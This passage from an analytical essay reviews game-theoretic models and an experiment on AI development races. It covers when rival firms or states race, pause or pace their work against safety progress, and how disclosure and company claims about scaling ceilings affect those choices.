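The critical number also determines how limits on computing power would affect safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With many firms, they also make it more dangerous, so limiting them both delays AGI and makes it safer. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because developers spend some of those resources on safety. A limit on computing power would then delay AGI but could make it more dangerous. Which case applies depends on whether the firms expect to gain from AGI, and that depends on how much it can do and how dangerous it is. A government that is unsure about the capability ceiling may therefore also be unsure whether its chip controls reduce the danger.

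Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager reach a compatible result in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). Cheaper computing power reduces safety if making more capable systems safe takes enough extra work. But a large enough subsidy to a single developer can raise safety to any level, because that developer can then be careful and still win. The subsidy would also create a different danger by giving one company a great deal of power.

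Other models treat an extra rival differently. Gan gives each added company its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed stock. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. This calculation holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given level of research. If each new company adds its own hazard instead, individual companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated. In Polborn's earlier model, additional players make everyone less reckless, probably because each has a smaller chance of the prize but faces the same disaster. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the disagreement comes from whether the model has firms divide a fixed budget between speed and safety or push towards a threshold that nobody can see.

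### People playing an AI race

All these models assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play the race for money. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each that round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

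Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. A winner could then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The prize was the same for everyone and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment tests how people respond to private risk and to rivals, but not how they would respond to a bigger prize or a shared catastrophe.

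Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but they found practically no difference (Cohen's d = −0.03, where 0.2 counts as small). Players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, played Unsafe more often than the other two groups (d = 0.34 and 0.32).

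The higher risk may have deterred so few people because the rules made a single unsafe round a good bet in every group. If both players choose Safe for all nine rounds, each can expect 59 points. If one of them plays a single unsafe round instead, that is enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90% group it carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so that player can expect about 99 points.

The more striking results came from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. That fits a coordination game, in which people race because they expect others to. But the effect was weaker in the statistical model that the researchers had specified in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others overall. In that model, if the player had just played safe, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds by about 1.3,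 compared with 1.9 in the unplanned analysis, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

People who are behind may well take more risks, as the paper's title suggests, but the experiment's evidence for this is even weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). When the researchers left out players' first-round choices, the p-value rose to 0.113. The pattern also disappeared after rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe.

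Language models don't seem to be good substitutes for human players in such experiments. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier models played the same game and followed more extreme policies than people had.

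## Models of pausing when the danger is shared

Pausing is a bigger step than taking more care over safety, and whether a company gains or loses by it depends mostly on what its rival does next. Four recent models examine this decision for two players who would both suffer from a disaster, whichever of them caused it. In the models' basic versions, neither player can hide its progress, though real rivals can. None of the models includes an explicit capability ceiling, but one could be added to each, for example through the value of the prize or the growth of profits.

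### Why the size of the disaster can cancel out

Tan models the end of a race, when either of two players could deploy AGI. The technology is worth V, and the player who deploys first, the leader, pays a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader gets a share 1 − S of the value while the follower gets S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

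Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better if

V > I/((1 − 2S)π)

Tan calls the right-hand side the *preemption threshold*. The *survival threshold* is the value above which the leader expects to gain anything at all from deploying:

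V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

Suppose I = 1, π = 0.5 and the loser gets nothing. The preemption threshold is then 2, however bad the catastrophe would be. The survival threshold is 12 if D = 10 and 22 if D = 20.

If an AGI is worth 10 and D is 10, the leader expects to lose 1 and the follower 5. If D is 20, they expect to lose 6 and 10. Leading is 4 points better than following in both cases, so both players hurry to deploy a system that each expects to lose from. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". It widens as D grows, because the survival threshold rises and the preemption threshold does not change. (Tan's proposition subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order, so its difference falls as D grows.) Firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can also race at an expected loss, but only if there are enough of them, whereas two players are enough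 in Tan's model.

When D is 10, a planner who cared about both players would wait until AGI was worth 22, because a catastrophe would cause them a combined loss of 20. So even a company that never deployed at an expected loss to itself would deploy too early.

Tan does find one way that D affects the race, which is to speed it up. Suppose a company thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has 45%. Following then carries a greater risk of catastrophe than leading, which lowers the company's preemption threshold from 2 to 1 if D is 10, and to zero if D is 20. Tan calls this extra incentive the *saviour premium*, and sees it in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. Two rivals can each believe that they are the careful one. A company that believes this and expects a high ceiling, and therefore a very dangerous technology, may hurry the most.

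Although Tan builds on real-options theory, neither threshold includes the volatility of V or its growth rate. Tan acknowledges this and leaves it to later work to price the option to wait. The model therefore can't be used to judge whether it is worth waiting to learn where the ceiling is. Tan lets π rise with the time spent on safety research, but waiting doesn't make the system safer in the model, because it compares leading and following at a single date, when neither choice adds research time.

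A ceiling would affect the model mainly through V, the value of AGI. If the ceiling keeps V below 2, neither player deploys. If the players are unsure about the ceiling, we can add a ceiling belief, q, and assume that a low ceiling brings neither value nor danger, though the leader still pays I. With q = 0.5 and D = 10, the preemption threshold rises from 2 to 4 and the survival threshold from 12 to 14. So doubt about the ceiling postpones the race, but the range of V in which the players race at a loss stays just as wide.

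### If the rival might wait too

The cancellation rests on an assumption that is easy to miss. A player who waits becomes the follower, which means that the rival deploys at once. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back can expect peace to continue. In that case the threshold for a first strike is

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

which rises with D. This is the survival threshold with S set to zero. So the whole difference between the two cases lies in what happens to a player who holds back.

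*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works as a reply, though it doesn't mention Tan. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. Building it while the rival holds back is then a bad bet if the probability of doom is above

W/(W + D)

where W is the value of winning and D is how bad doom would be. If doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the crossover is 1%. Above that point the race is a coordination game, and how bad it would be to lose the race has no effect on where the point lies.

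We can put the same possibility into Tan's example by giving both players zero if neither deploys. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first. With V and D both at 10, one player's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −5 |
| Deploy | −1 | −3 |

A player should wait if it thinks the rival is at least 67% likely to wait. If D is 20, waiting yields 0 if the rival waits and −10 if the rival deploys, while deploying yields −6 and −8 respectively. The player should then wait if it thinks the rival is at least 25% likely to wait. So a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier when there is some chance that the rival will hold back.

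It also turns out that Tan's thresholds mark the borders between different games. The table keeps D at 10.

| Value of AGI | Best reply if the rival waits | Best reply if the rival deploys | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Wait | Wait | No race |
| 2 to 12 | Wait | Deploy | Coordination game |
| 12 to 22 | Deploy | Deploy | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 22 | Deploy | Deploy | Both gain on average |

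The suicide region is therefore the part of the table where a mutual pause could hold without enforcement. A higher ceiling that raised V from 10 to 15 and left D unchanged would turn the coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. If D also rose to 20, the game would remain a coordination game.

Tan answers that the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which a large enough shared loss also produces a coordination game, describes players who have yet to start racing, whereas Tan's describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. That default seems right for a rival who is days from deploying and can't be reached, but wrong for one who is a year away or who would stop if the other side stopped. Tan partly concedes this, saying that a leader could go back to weighing gains against losses if it knew its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time.

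The same disagreement affects what to expect from a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens everyone. Tan predicts that it would hardly slow the race unless it led to new rules, because it only raises the players' estimates of D. But in the example above, a pause needs 67% trust when D is 10 and only 25% when D is 20.

A plateau could also change the game. Suppose AGI's value stays at 10 while safety research raises π from 0.5. Once π passes 0.55, deploying while the rival waits becomes worthwhile. Both players gain on average from a race to deploy only when π passes 0.7. Between those values they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so partial progress on safety can make a pause harder to maintain before making it unnecessary.

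Tan suggests changing the payoffs. If the loser got about 45% of AGI's value, the suicide region in the example would disappear. It would also disappear if the leader alone faced an additional liability of 2D for an unsafe system, though Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin as collateral. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, looks at faster safety research instead, and shows that the region exists only if

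(1 − π)D > IS/(1 − 2S)

If the winner takes everything, the right side is zero and the region lasts as long as there is any danger. If the loser gets a tenth, the region in the example disappears once the system is 98.75% likely to be safe. By Tan's formula for safety research, a field that needs two years to reach 50% would need almost 13 years to reach 98.75%, or a little over six if it learned twice as fast. Kapelko proposes funding the extra research through a voluntary intermediary that would arrange collaborations between AI companies and charge a fee equal to the added danger. The scheme fails if too much of the research it funds also speeds up capabilities.

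### When profit growth no longer covers the risk

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh let the rival respond. Two firms improve their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop for good, and each sees immediately when the other stops. Only new development is dangerous. A firm that goes on for another month raises all its future profits by some percentage, and runs some risk of losing all of them. It should therefore continue as long as

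proportional profit growth > hazard rate of disaster

If development raises a firm's profits at 30% a year, the firm continues when the hazard is 20% a year and stops when it is 40%. The size of its profits does not affect the decision, because the gain and the loss are both proportional to profits.

Rivalry distorts the growth rate each firm sees. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology raises a firm's profits at 30% a year and also takes customers from its rival. When the two firms are level, each sees a growth rate of 80% from its own development if the rival stands still. If both advance, neither gains customers from the other, and the true rate is 30%. The hazard starts at 20% a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. The paper's formulas give the following results.

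| | When development stops | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best common stopping date for the two firms | 1.0 years | 22% |
| Earliest possible in equilibrium | 1.9 years | 44% |
| Latest possible in equilibrium | 3.5 years | 78% |

So the firms do stop, but late. In any equilibrium, development ends by 3.5 years, because by then a firm gains nothing from continuing even if its rival has stopped. Each firm knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too. In Tan's model, by contrast, a player who holds back loses the race.

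Company heads seem to see themselves in a similar position. Fudenberg and Koh cite remarks from the January 2026 World Economic Forum, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would back a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

A capability ceiling drives profit growth towards zero, so even a small hazard eventually exceeds it. Fudenberg and Koh have an example with this shape, in which a firm's growth rate after t years is Ae^(−t) and a larger A means that profits level off higher up. If A is 2, a firm can multiply its profits by at most 7.4. At a constant hazard of 50% a year it stops after 1.4 years, having run a 50% risk of disaster. If A is 4, the limit is a 55-fold increase, and the firm stops after 2.1 years and a 65% risk. If the higher ceiling also doubles the hazard, the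 firm stops after 1.4 years again, but the risk it has run by then is 75%. (These figures leave out any effect of the rival's technology on the firm's growth rate.)

In all three cases the firm stops short of the ceiling, because the last improvements aren't worth the danger. Firms that already earn a lot may stop even sooner. In another example, a larger market makes the firm stop earlier, because the same technical advance raises profits by a smaller percentage.

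However, profits may stop growing at a different level of AI capability than danger does. Customers might notice little difference between two chatbots even if one is much better at designing pathogens. Companies that watched only their revenue would then have a commercial reason to stop while the danger was still growing, which is the most favourable case for a pause. If dangerous abilities levelled off while commercial ones kept improving, there would be little reason to pause.

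Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that the hazard per unit of development never falls, so nobody in their model can pause, make the technology safer and start again.

### Letting safety catch up

Fudenberg and Koh's next paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), allows that kind of pause. It adds a safety threshold that rises at a fixed speed g. Each firm can choose any development speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen even during a pause, until the threshold catches up. *Pacing* means developing at speed g, along the threshold.

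Let α be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits at full speed, and β the smaller rate at which its rival's development lowers them. In the simplest version the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), at the price of λ. Both therefore prefer pacing if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β). But a leader that slows down against a racing rival gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's development goes on hurting it either way. This produces three regions:

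| Hazard rate | With α = 0.6, β = 0.4, g = 0.5 | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 10% a year | Racing only |
| Between the two | 10% to 30% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 30% a year | Pacing only |

In the middle region, the firms can still end up racing. With a discount rate of 25% and a hazard of 20%, pacing is worth 6.7 times a firm's current yearly profit and racing is worth only 4 times, but neither firm can get the better result by slowing down alone.

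Greater danger, greater patience and faster safety progress all encourage restraint in this model. If g rises to 0.8, the borders fall to 4% and 12%, so a hazard of 8%, which had allowed only racing, now also allows pacing. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

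A pause can also come too late. Suppose the hazard is 20% and two equally advanced firms are already above the threshold. If they pause, they still face danger and their profits don't grow until safety catches up. If that would take more than about two years, both firms prefer to keep racing forever, although they would have kept pace with safety had they started at the threshold.

Profits in these formulas grow without limit as long as development continues. Fudenberg and Koh's more general version also excludes a plateau, because it assumes that a firm's own development always raises its profits by at least some fixed proportion. To show the effect of a ceiling, the following example stops capability at a known height and keeps the other numbers, with a hazard of 5% a year. The firms start level with each other, on the safety threshold, and pacing takes twice as long as racing to reach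 the ceiling. Values are multiples of current yearly profit.

| Distance to the ceiling | Both pace | Both race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year of racing | 4.69 | 4.41 |
| 2 years | 5.20 | 4.84 |
| 5 years | 6.07 | 6.05 |
| 10 years | 6.53 | 7.56 |
| No ceiling | 6.67 | 10.00 |

With a hazard of 5% and no ceiling, racing is the only outcome. If there is a ceiling less than about five years away, both firms would rather pace, because racing brings the gains forward only a little, while the danger lasts until safety arrives. If the ceiling is one year away, pacing holds even without the threat of retaliation, since racing while the rival keeps pacing is worth 4.60, less than pacing. At two years, racing alone is worth 5.56, more than pacing, so pacing holds only if the rival would respond by racing too.

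Suppose the firms are unsure whether there is a ceiling one year ahead. Let q be the probability that there is none, and assume that pacing firms switch to racing if they reach that point and find no ceiling. At this low hazard, both firms prefer to race from the start if q is above about 24%, so a modest belief in a high ceiling is enough to rule out pacing. At a hazard of 20%, pacing is better than racing even if there is no ceiling at all.

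### Is doubt about superintelligence a reason to pause?

Roussel and colleagues argue that the danger is shared. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 1 − W. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe, in which both states lose C. The states are in one of four "worlds", depending on C and on how far ahead one state is.

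In *Safe Harmony* both states pause, and in *Preemption* both race. *Trust* is a coordination game. *Subversion* occurs only when the states are unequal. The front-runner pauses out of caution, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. If the winner takes everything and the front-runner would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, the paper's formulas imply that *Subversion* occurs when C is between 1.35 and 3.56. Both states race below that range and pause above it.

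Their claim depends on σ, which they describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A higher σ sharply lowers the value of C at which a pause can hold. The table shows this for two equal states when the winner takes everything.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium | C = 1.59 | C = 0.76 |
| Mutual racing stops being one | C = 8.86 | C = 2.16 |
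| Chance that a racing state beats a pausing one | 82% | 68% |

The last row explains the other two. In the formulas, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them builds superintelligence however large σ is. The parameter σ measures the noise in who wins, and more noise makes speed less useful. This is a sound argument for a pause, but it doesn't depend on AI capabilities having a low ceiling.

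If both states pause under the model's "moratorium", one of them still gets superintelligence safely, and each has an even chance of being that state. A real ban would keep superintelligence from both states for as long as it lasted, so they would find it harder to accept than the model suggests.

Uncertainty about the ceiling is easy to add by assuming that superintelligence is possible only with probability q. As in Abraham and colleagues' model, this doesn't change any decision unless racing has some consequence even if the ceiling is low.

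Suppose that σ is 0.1 and C is 1, so that racing against a pausing rival gains a state 0.072 if superintelligence is possible. If racing also costs 0.05 whether or not superintelligence is possible, the state should race only if q is above 0.69. Doubt favours a pause here because the money might be wasted. Suppose instead that C is 3 and racing costs nothing extra. Racing then loses 0.173 if superintelligence is possible, so two states confident that it is possible could keep a pause. If racing also brings a commercial gain of 0.05 when the ceiling is low, a state with a q below 0.22 would break the pause. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether large investments in AI pay for themselves without superintelligence.

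Roussel and colleagues also argue that a pause is becoming more likely because governments and the public see a growing danger. They cite opinion polls, expert statements and the founding of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has spread since 2023, but not that any government thinks losing control would be 1.59 times as bad as winning is good, let alone 8.86 times.

### When belief in a high ceiling favours a pause

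Growing confidence in a high ceiling makes a pause easier to accept if it raises the expected damage by a larger proportion than the expected prize. In Tan's notation, and leaving out the cost of deployment, a player gains by deploying against a waiting rival if the expected prize, πV, is greater than the expected damage, (1 − π)D. If V is 10, D is 80 and π is 0.9, the expected prize is 9 and the expected damage is 8. A higher ceiling that tripled both V and D would make these 27 and 24, so the net gain from breaking a pause would rise from 1 to 3. But if more capable systems are also harder to make safe, and π falls to 0.8, they become 24 and 48, and the player no longer gains by deploying. Two people who expect the same ceiling can therefore disagree about a pause because only one of them thinks safety gets harder as capability rises.

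In the pacing model, λ has to grow proportionally more than α and β for the same thing to happen. In this model, a pause also has a better chance if the firms agree to it while they are still close to the safety threshold. Someone who expects capability to rise far and quickly will see more need for a pause, but may also conclude that safety is already too far behind to make waiting worthwhile.

The less worried player determines how fast both move here too, as in Abraham and colleagues' model. Suppose AGI is worth 10 in Tan's original example, and one company thinks it would lose 20 in a catastrophe while its rival thinks it would lose 4. The rival expects to gain 2 by deploying even if the first company waits, so it will deploy. The first company then expects to lose 10 by following but only 6 by leading, so it hurries too.

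## What rivals know about each other and about the ceiling

Most players so far could see how far a rival had got and when it stopped. An AI company has to guess both, as well as what its rival has learned about the technology.

Learning that a rival is two months ahead changes a company's chance of winning, but not the prize or the danger. The company may put less effort into the race if it is far behind, or cut corners if it is nearly level. Learning that much larger models still improve raises the ceiling belief, q, of everyone who hears it, including the leader. A single published training result can show both how far ahead a rival is and that larger models still improve.

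### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the team with the higher score always won. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Each of two states again has a random capability x, between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s. Its performance is k = x − s, and state 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

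The parameter m is the race's *decisiveness*. If m is 0, the winner is chosen at random. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time if m is 5 and 88% if m is 20. The danger and the payoffs are the same as in Armstrong and colleagues' race, and η stands for enmity, which is how much a state minds losing to its rival.

If capabilities are public, two states with exactly equal capability each choose a safety level of 2/(mη), or full safety if that is above 1. With an enmity η of 0.9, they choose full safety unless m is above 2.2, because cutting corners would improve their chances of winning too little to justify the risk. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's payoffs.

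| Decisiveness (m) | Level rivals | Capability gap of 0.45 | Capability gap of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | 56% | 44% | 15% |
| 10 | 78% | 57% | 18% |
| Higher performance always wins | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Disclosure can raise or lower risk. If m is 10, two states compete much less when they discover a large gap between them, but compete intensely when they discover they are level.

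If capabilities are private, each state knows its own capability but can't adjust to its rival's. A weak state suspects it is behind and cuts safety, even when its rival is too far ahead to catch. In the limit where the state with higher performance always wins, a state with capability x and enmity η chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), as long as that is below 1. For example, a state with a capability of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.9 chooses 0.16, whichever rival it faces.

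In the paper's main numerical case, µ is 1.44 and η is 0.9. Private information is more dangerous than public information until decisiveness, m, reaches about 6, and public information is more dangerous above that. At an m of 6, a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%. As decisiveness falls, well-informed rivals quickly become more careful, while weak states that don't know where they stand do so more slowly.

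Even in the most decisive races, whether openness is worse depends on how widely capabilities vary, as the paper's limiting formulas show for an enmity of 0.9.

| Highest possible capability (µ) | Neither state knows even its own capability | Each knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% | 38% |

With private information, most of the danger comes from races in which both states are weak, and as the range widens, these become rare faster than close races do. The figures in the first column are lowest because a state that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that this ignorance is never more dangerous than private information, though no AI company could choose not to know its own strength.

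The paper illustrates the model with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up the race, but the Americans couldn't check the claim, believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, the first satellite, publicly demonstrated Soviet capability to a close rival, and it also started a race. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and this didn't provoke any rival to build its own. These cases were picked to fit the model, so they show how the mechanism might work but don't test it.

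Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the technology builds on an existing one, and less decisive when researchers must search widely for an idea that works. A company that thinks scaling known methods will lead to transformative AI should therefore think that a lead in computing power matters a lot. If it thinks those methods are near their ceiling, it should expect that the next breakthrough could come from anyone. Evidence that scaling still works can therefore make it more dangerous for close rivals to learn that they are close.

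The atomic bomb followed this pattern. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States spent heavily on building one. The paper warns that hype about rapid, certain progress could have the same effect without good reason. It gives the example of the excitement over language models in 2023, which looks much better founded now than it did then.

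A rival's beliefs about decisiveness matter too. A state that expects luck to decide the race may still cut corners on safety if it thinks its rival expects luck to matter little. The paper assumes that both states know m, the measure of decisiveness, and leaves differing beliefs to later work.

The tables are also based on the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If winner and loser instead contribute equally to safety, each state gets less of the benefit of its own care. With this change, when neither state knows its own capability, the disaster risk in the middle row rises from 20% to 56%. Equal contribution seems closer to AI, where companies that are behind also train and release powerful models. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

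### Noticing that a rival has stopped

A company that wants to pause needs to know what its rival is doing as well as how capable that rival is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh drop their assumption that each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and instead have the news arrive after a random delay. Until the rival learns that the other firm has stopped, it keeps advancing and taking that firm's customers, and the danger continues.

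In their example, a firm's own development raises its profits at 50% a year, and its rival's development lowers them at 25% a year. The discount rate is 10%, and the hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within the first year. Stopping together is worth 10 times current yearly profit, and racing forever is worth 1.2 times. Stopping first is worth 9.1 times if the rival finds out after a month on average, and 4.7 times if it takes a year.

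For the extremely dangerous technology in this example, racing forever can be an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 years. At a hazard rate of 0.6, the threshold falls to seven years.

With faster detection, both firms eventually stop, but each would like to stop second and gain a little ground before its rival notices. So both continue for some time after they would prefer to have stopped. When detection is fast, this extra time shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay, because a shorter delay leaves less to gain by holding out.

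### Trust, and how transparency can backfire

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but it might be convinced that the ceiling is low and the technology harmless. If detection takes two years on average, their example has three zones of trust.

| Probability that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
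| Below 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop together at once, or both may race forever |
| Above 17% | Two willing firms probably stop, and more trust makes this more likely |

At a probability of 50%, two willing firms race forever at most 4% of the time. In the middle zone, a firm would stop at an agreed moment if it expected the other to stop too, but wouldn't stop first.

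Faster detection can wreck an agreement to stop together, even though it seems like it should help. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that the other is willing to stop. Instead of stopping on the agreed date, a firm could keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped. If the rival did stop, this needlessly prolongs the danger, but faster detection makes the delay shorter. If the rival never stops, the firm avoids falling behind, which is worth 0.44 times its yearly profit.

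With a three-year detection delay, holding out costs 5.4 times yearly profit if the rival did stop. The expected cost is 0.44 times yearly profit and the expected benefit is 0.40, so the firm keeps the agreement. With a one-year delay, confirmation comes sooner and the expected cost falls to 0.26, so the firm holds out. Its rival reasons the same way, and both race until disaster.

At this level of trust, stopping together works if the average delay is longer than about 2.3 years or shorter than about seven months, but fails in between. Below seven months, a firm is willing to stop first because a willing rival will follow soon enough. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm even where a large improvement would help. Some trust is needed even with instant detection, because each firm must put the chance that the other is willing to stop above about 5%.

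These probabilities are low because the danger is so great. With a six-month delay, the minimum is 8% at a hazard rate of 1 and 19% at a hazard rate of 0.6. The harm from better monitoring also depends on stopping being permanent. Companies that could restart would have less reason to wait for confirmation, because they could stop, check whether the rival had stopped too, and resume if it hadn't.

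### Models that rivals can't see yet

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can race or pace themselves to match safety progress. They then add a fixed lag between building a model and releasing it, and rivals see only released models. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can therefore build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, an eight-month lag allows a lead worth four months of full-speed work.

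The next table shows the longest lag at which pacing remains an equilibrium. It uses the numbers from the earlier pacing example, in which pacing and racing were both equilibria at hazard rates between 10% and 30% a year.

| Hazard rate | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 11% | 4 months |
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 1.7 years |
| 20% | 3.6 years |
| 25% | 6.9 years |
| 30% or more | Any lag |

A lag of a few months, which is common in AI, would thus break an agreement only when the danger is barely large enough to support one. But the model assumes that an unreleased system brings neither profit nor danger. If a company can use such a system to speed up its research, a secret lead should grow, and the same lag would do more damage to the agreement. An unreleased system can also cause a disaster inside the company before rivals know it exists.

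The paper suggests that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by embedding an outside evaluator such as METR in the company. The evaluator would have to see systems during training, because testing them just before release would leave most of the lag in place.

### When to believe a company about the ceiling

All these models assume that everyone knows the danger and the rewards of development. In reality, the company that trains the largest AI model is the first to learn whether it was worth the money, and outsiders mostly find out from that company.

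An AI company has reasons to exaggerate its progress. Investors will pay for another large training run only if they expect it to work, and ambitious researchers want to join a company that is still making progress. It also has reasons to play its results down. A regulator may impose stricter rules on a technology that is advancing fast, and a rival that hears of a successful method may copy it. The company can tailor private briefings more freely than public statements, which reach all these audiences at once.

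A claim is informative only if a company with bad results would be less likely to make it than one with good results. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 50% chance that scaling still works, and that all companies with good results and 80% of those with bad results announce that there is no wall in sight. The announcement should raise the investor's estimate only to 56%. If companies instead had to publish evidence that only 10% of those with bad results could fake or cherry-pick, the estimate should rise to 91%.

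Statements against a company's interest deserve more weight. For example, Pachocki said at a product launch in April 2026 that progress had been "surprisingly slow", although he softened the remark by promising large improvements. A company's warning that its own models are dangerous is harder to judge, because it may invite regulation but also advertises how powerful the models are.

An AI company's silence is also difficult to interpret, because the company may be hiding a plateau from its investors or a breakthrough from its rivals. If good news were always worth sharing, outsiders could infer that a quiet company had bad news.

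OpenAI's loss record is much better evidence than a slogan because it gives figures for a series of models, and later releases can support or contradict those figures. But the test data come from the company's own code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and OpenAI chose when to publish. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate that the improvement sped up in February 2026. OpenAI published in November, after about nine months of good results, and not during the flat years, when investors and rivals were wondering whether pretraining had stalled. The timing doesn't make the figures wrong, but a company that publishes on a fixed schedule is more believable because it can't wait for good results.

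Pachocki acknowledges that the record gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but argues that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. Mowshowitz thanks OpenAI for sharing the record "at a real cost to itself". OpenAI's willingness to accept this disadvantage is some evidence that it takes the problem seriously. It is weaker evidence that the numbers are accurate, because false numbers would reveal less to competitors.

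### Whether published loss records help rivals pause

Pachocki hopes that the record will be a step towards a scientific basis for pacing. An agreement to limit how fast capability grows needs a way to measure that growth. Tenobrus, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that loss is exactly the right measure but prefers it to computing power alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, which a limit on chips would not capture.

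The same post could also persuade a rival to spend more. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. On the day the record came out, Raschka wrote in response that pretraining was not plateauing. In the earlier investment example, a company facing a 20% chance of losing the prize by waiting should wait if its q is 0.4 and invest at once if it is 0.6. A convincing loss curve could easily raise a board's q from 0.4 to 0.6.

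Whether the news also makes a pause less likely depends on what the rival believes about danger. In the earlier two-country example, accelerating under a high ceiling harms both sides by 30. A sceptical country with a q of 0.1 always races, so its worried rival races too. If a published record raises the sceptic's q to 0.25, mutual restraint becomes possible, although each country must still be 87% sure that the other will hold back. But if the harm is only 10, the same news raises the gain from accelerating against a careful rival from 2.8 to 4. A loss curve doesn't show which case applies, because it measures how well a model predicts text, not how hard the model is to control. Companies that want to encourage a pause by publishing their records would also need to publish what they know about the danger.

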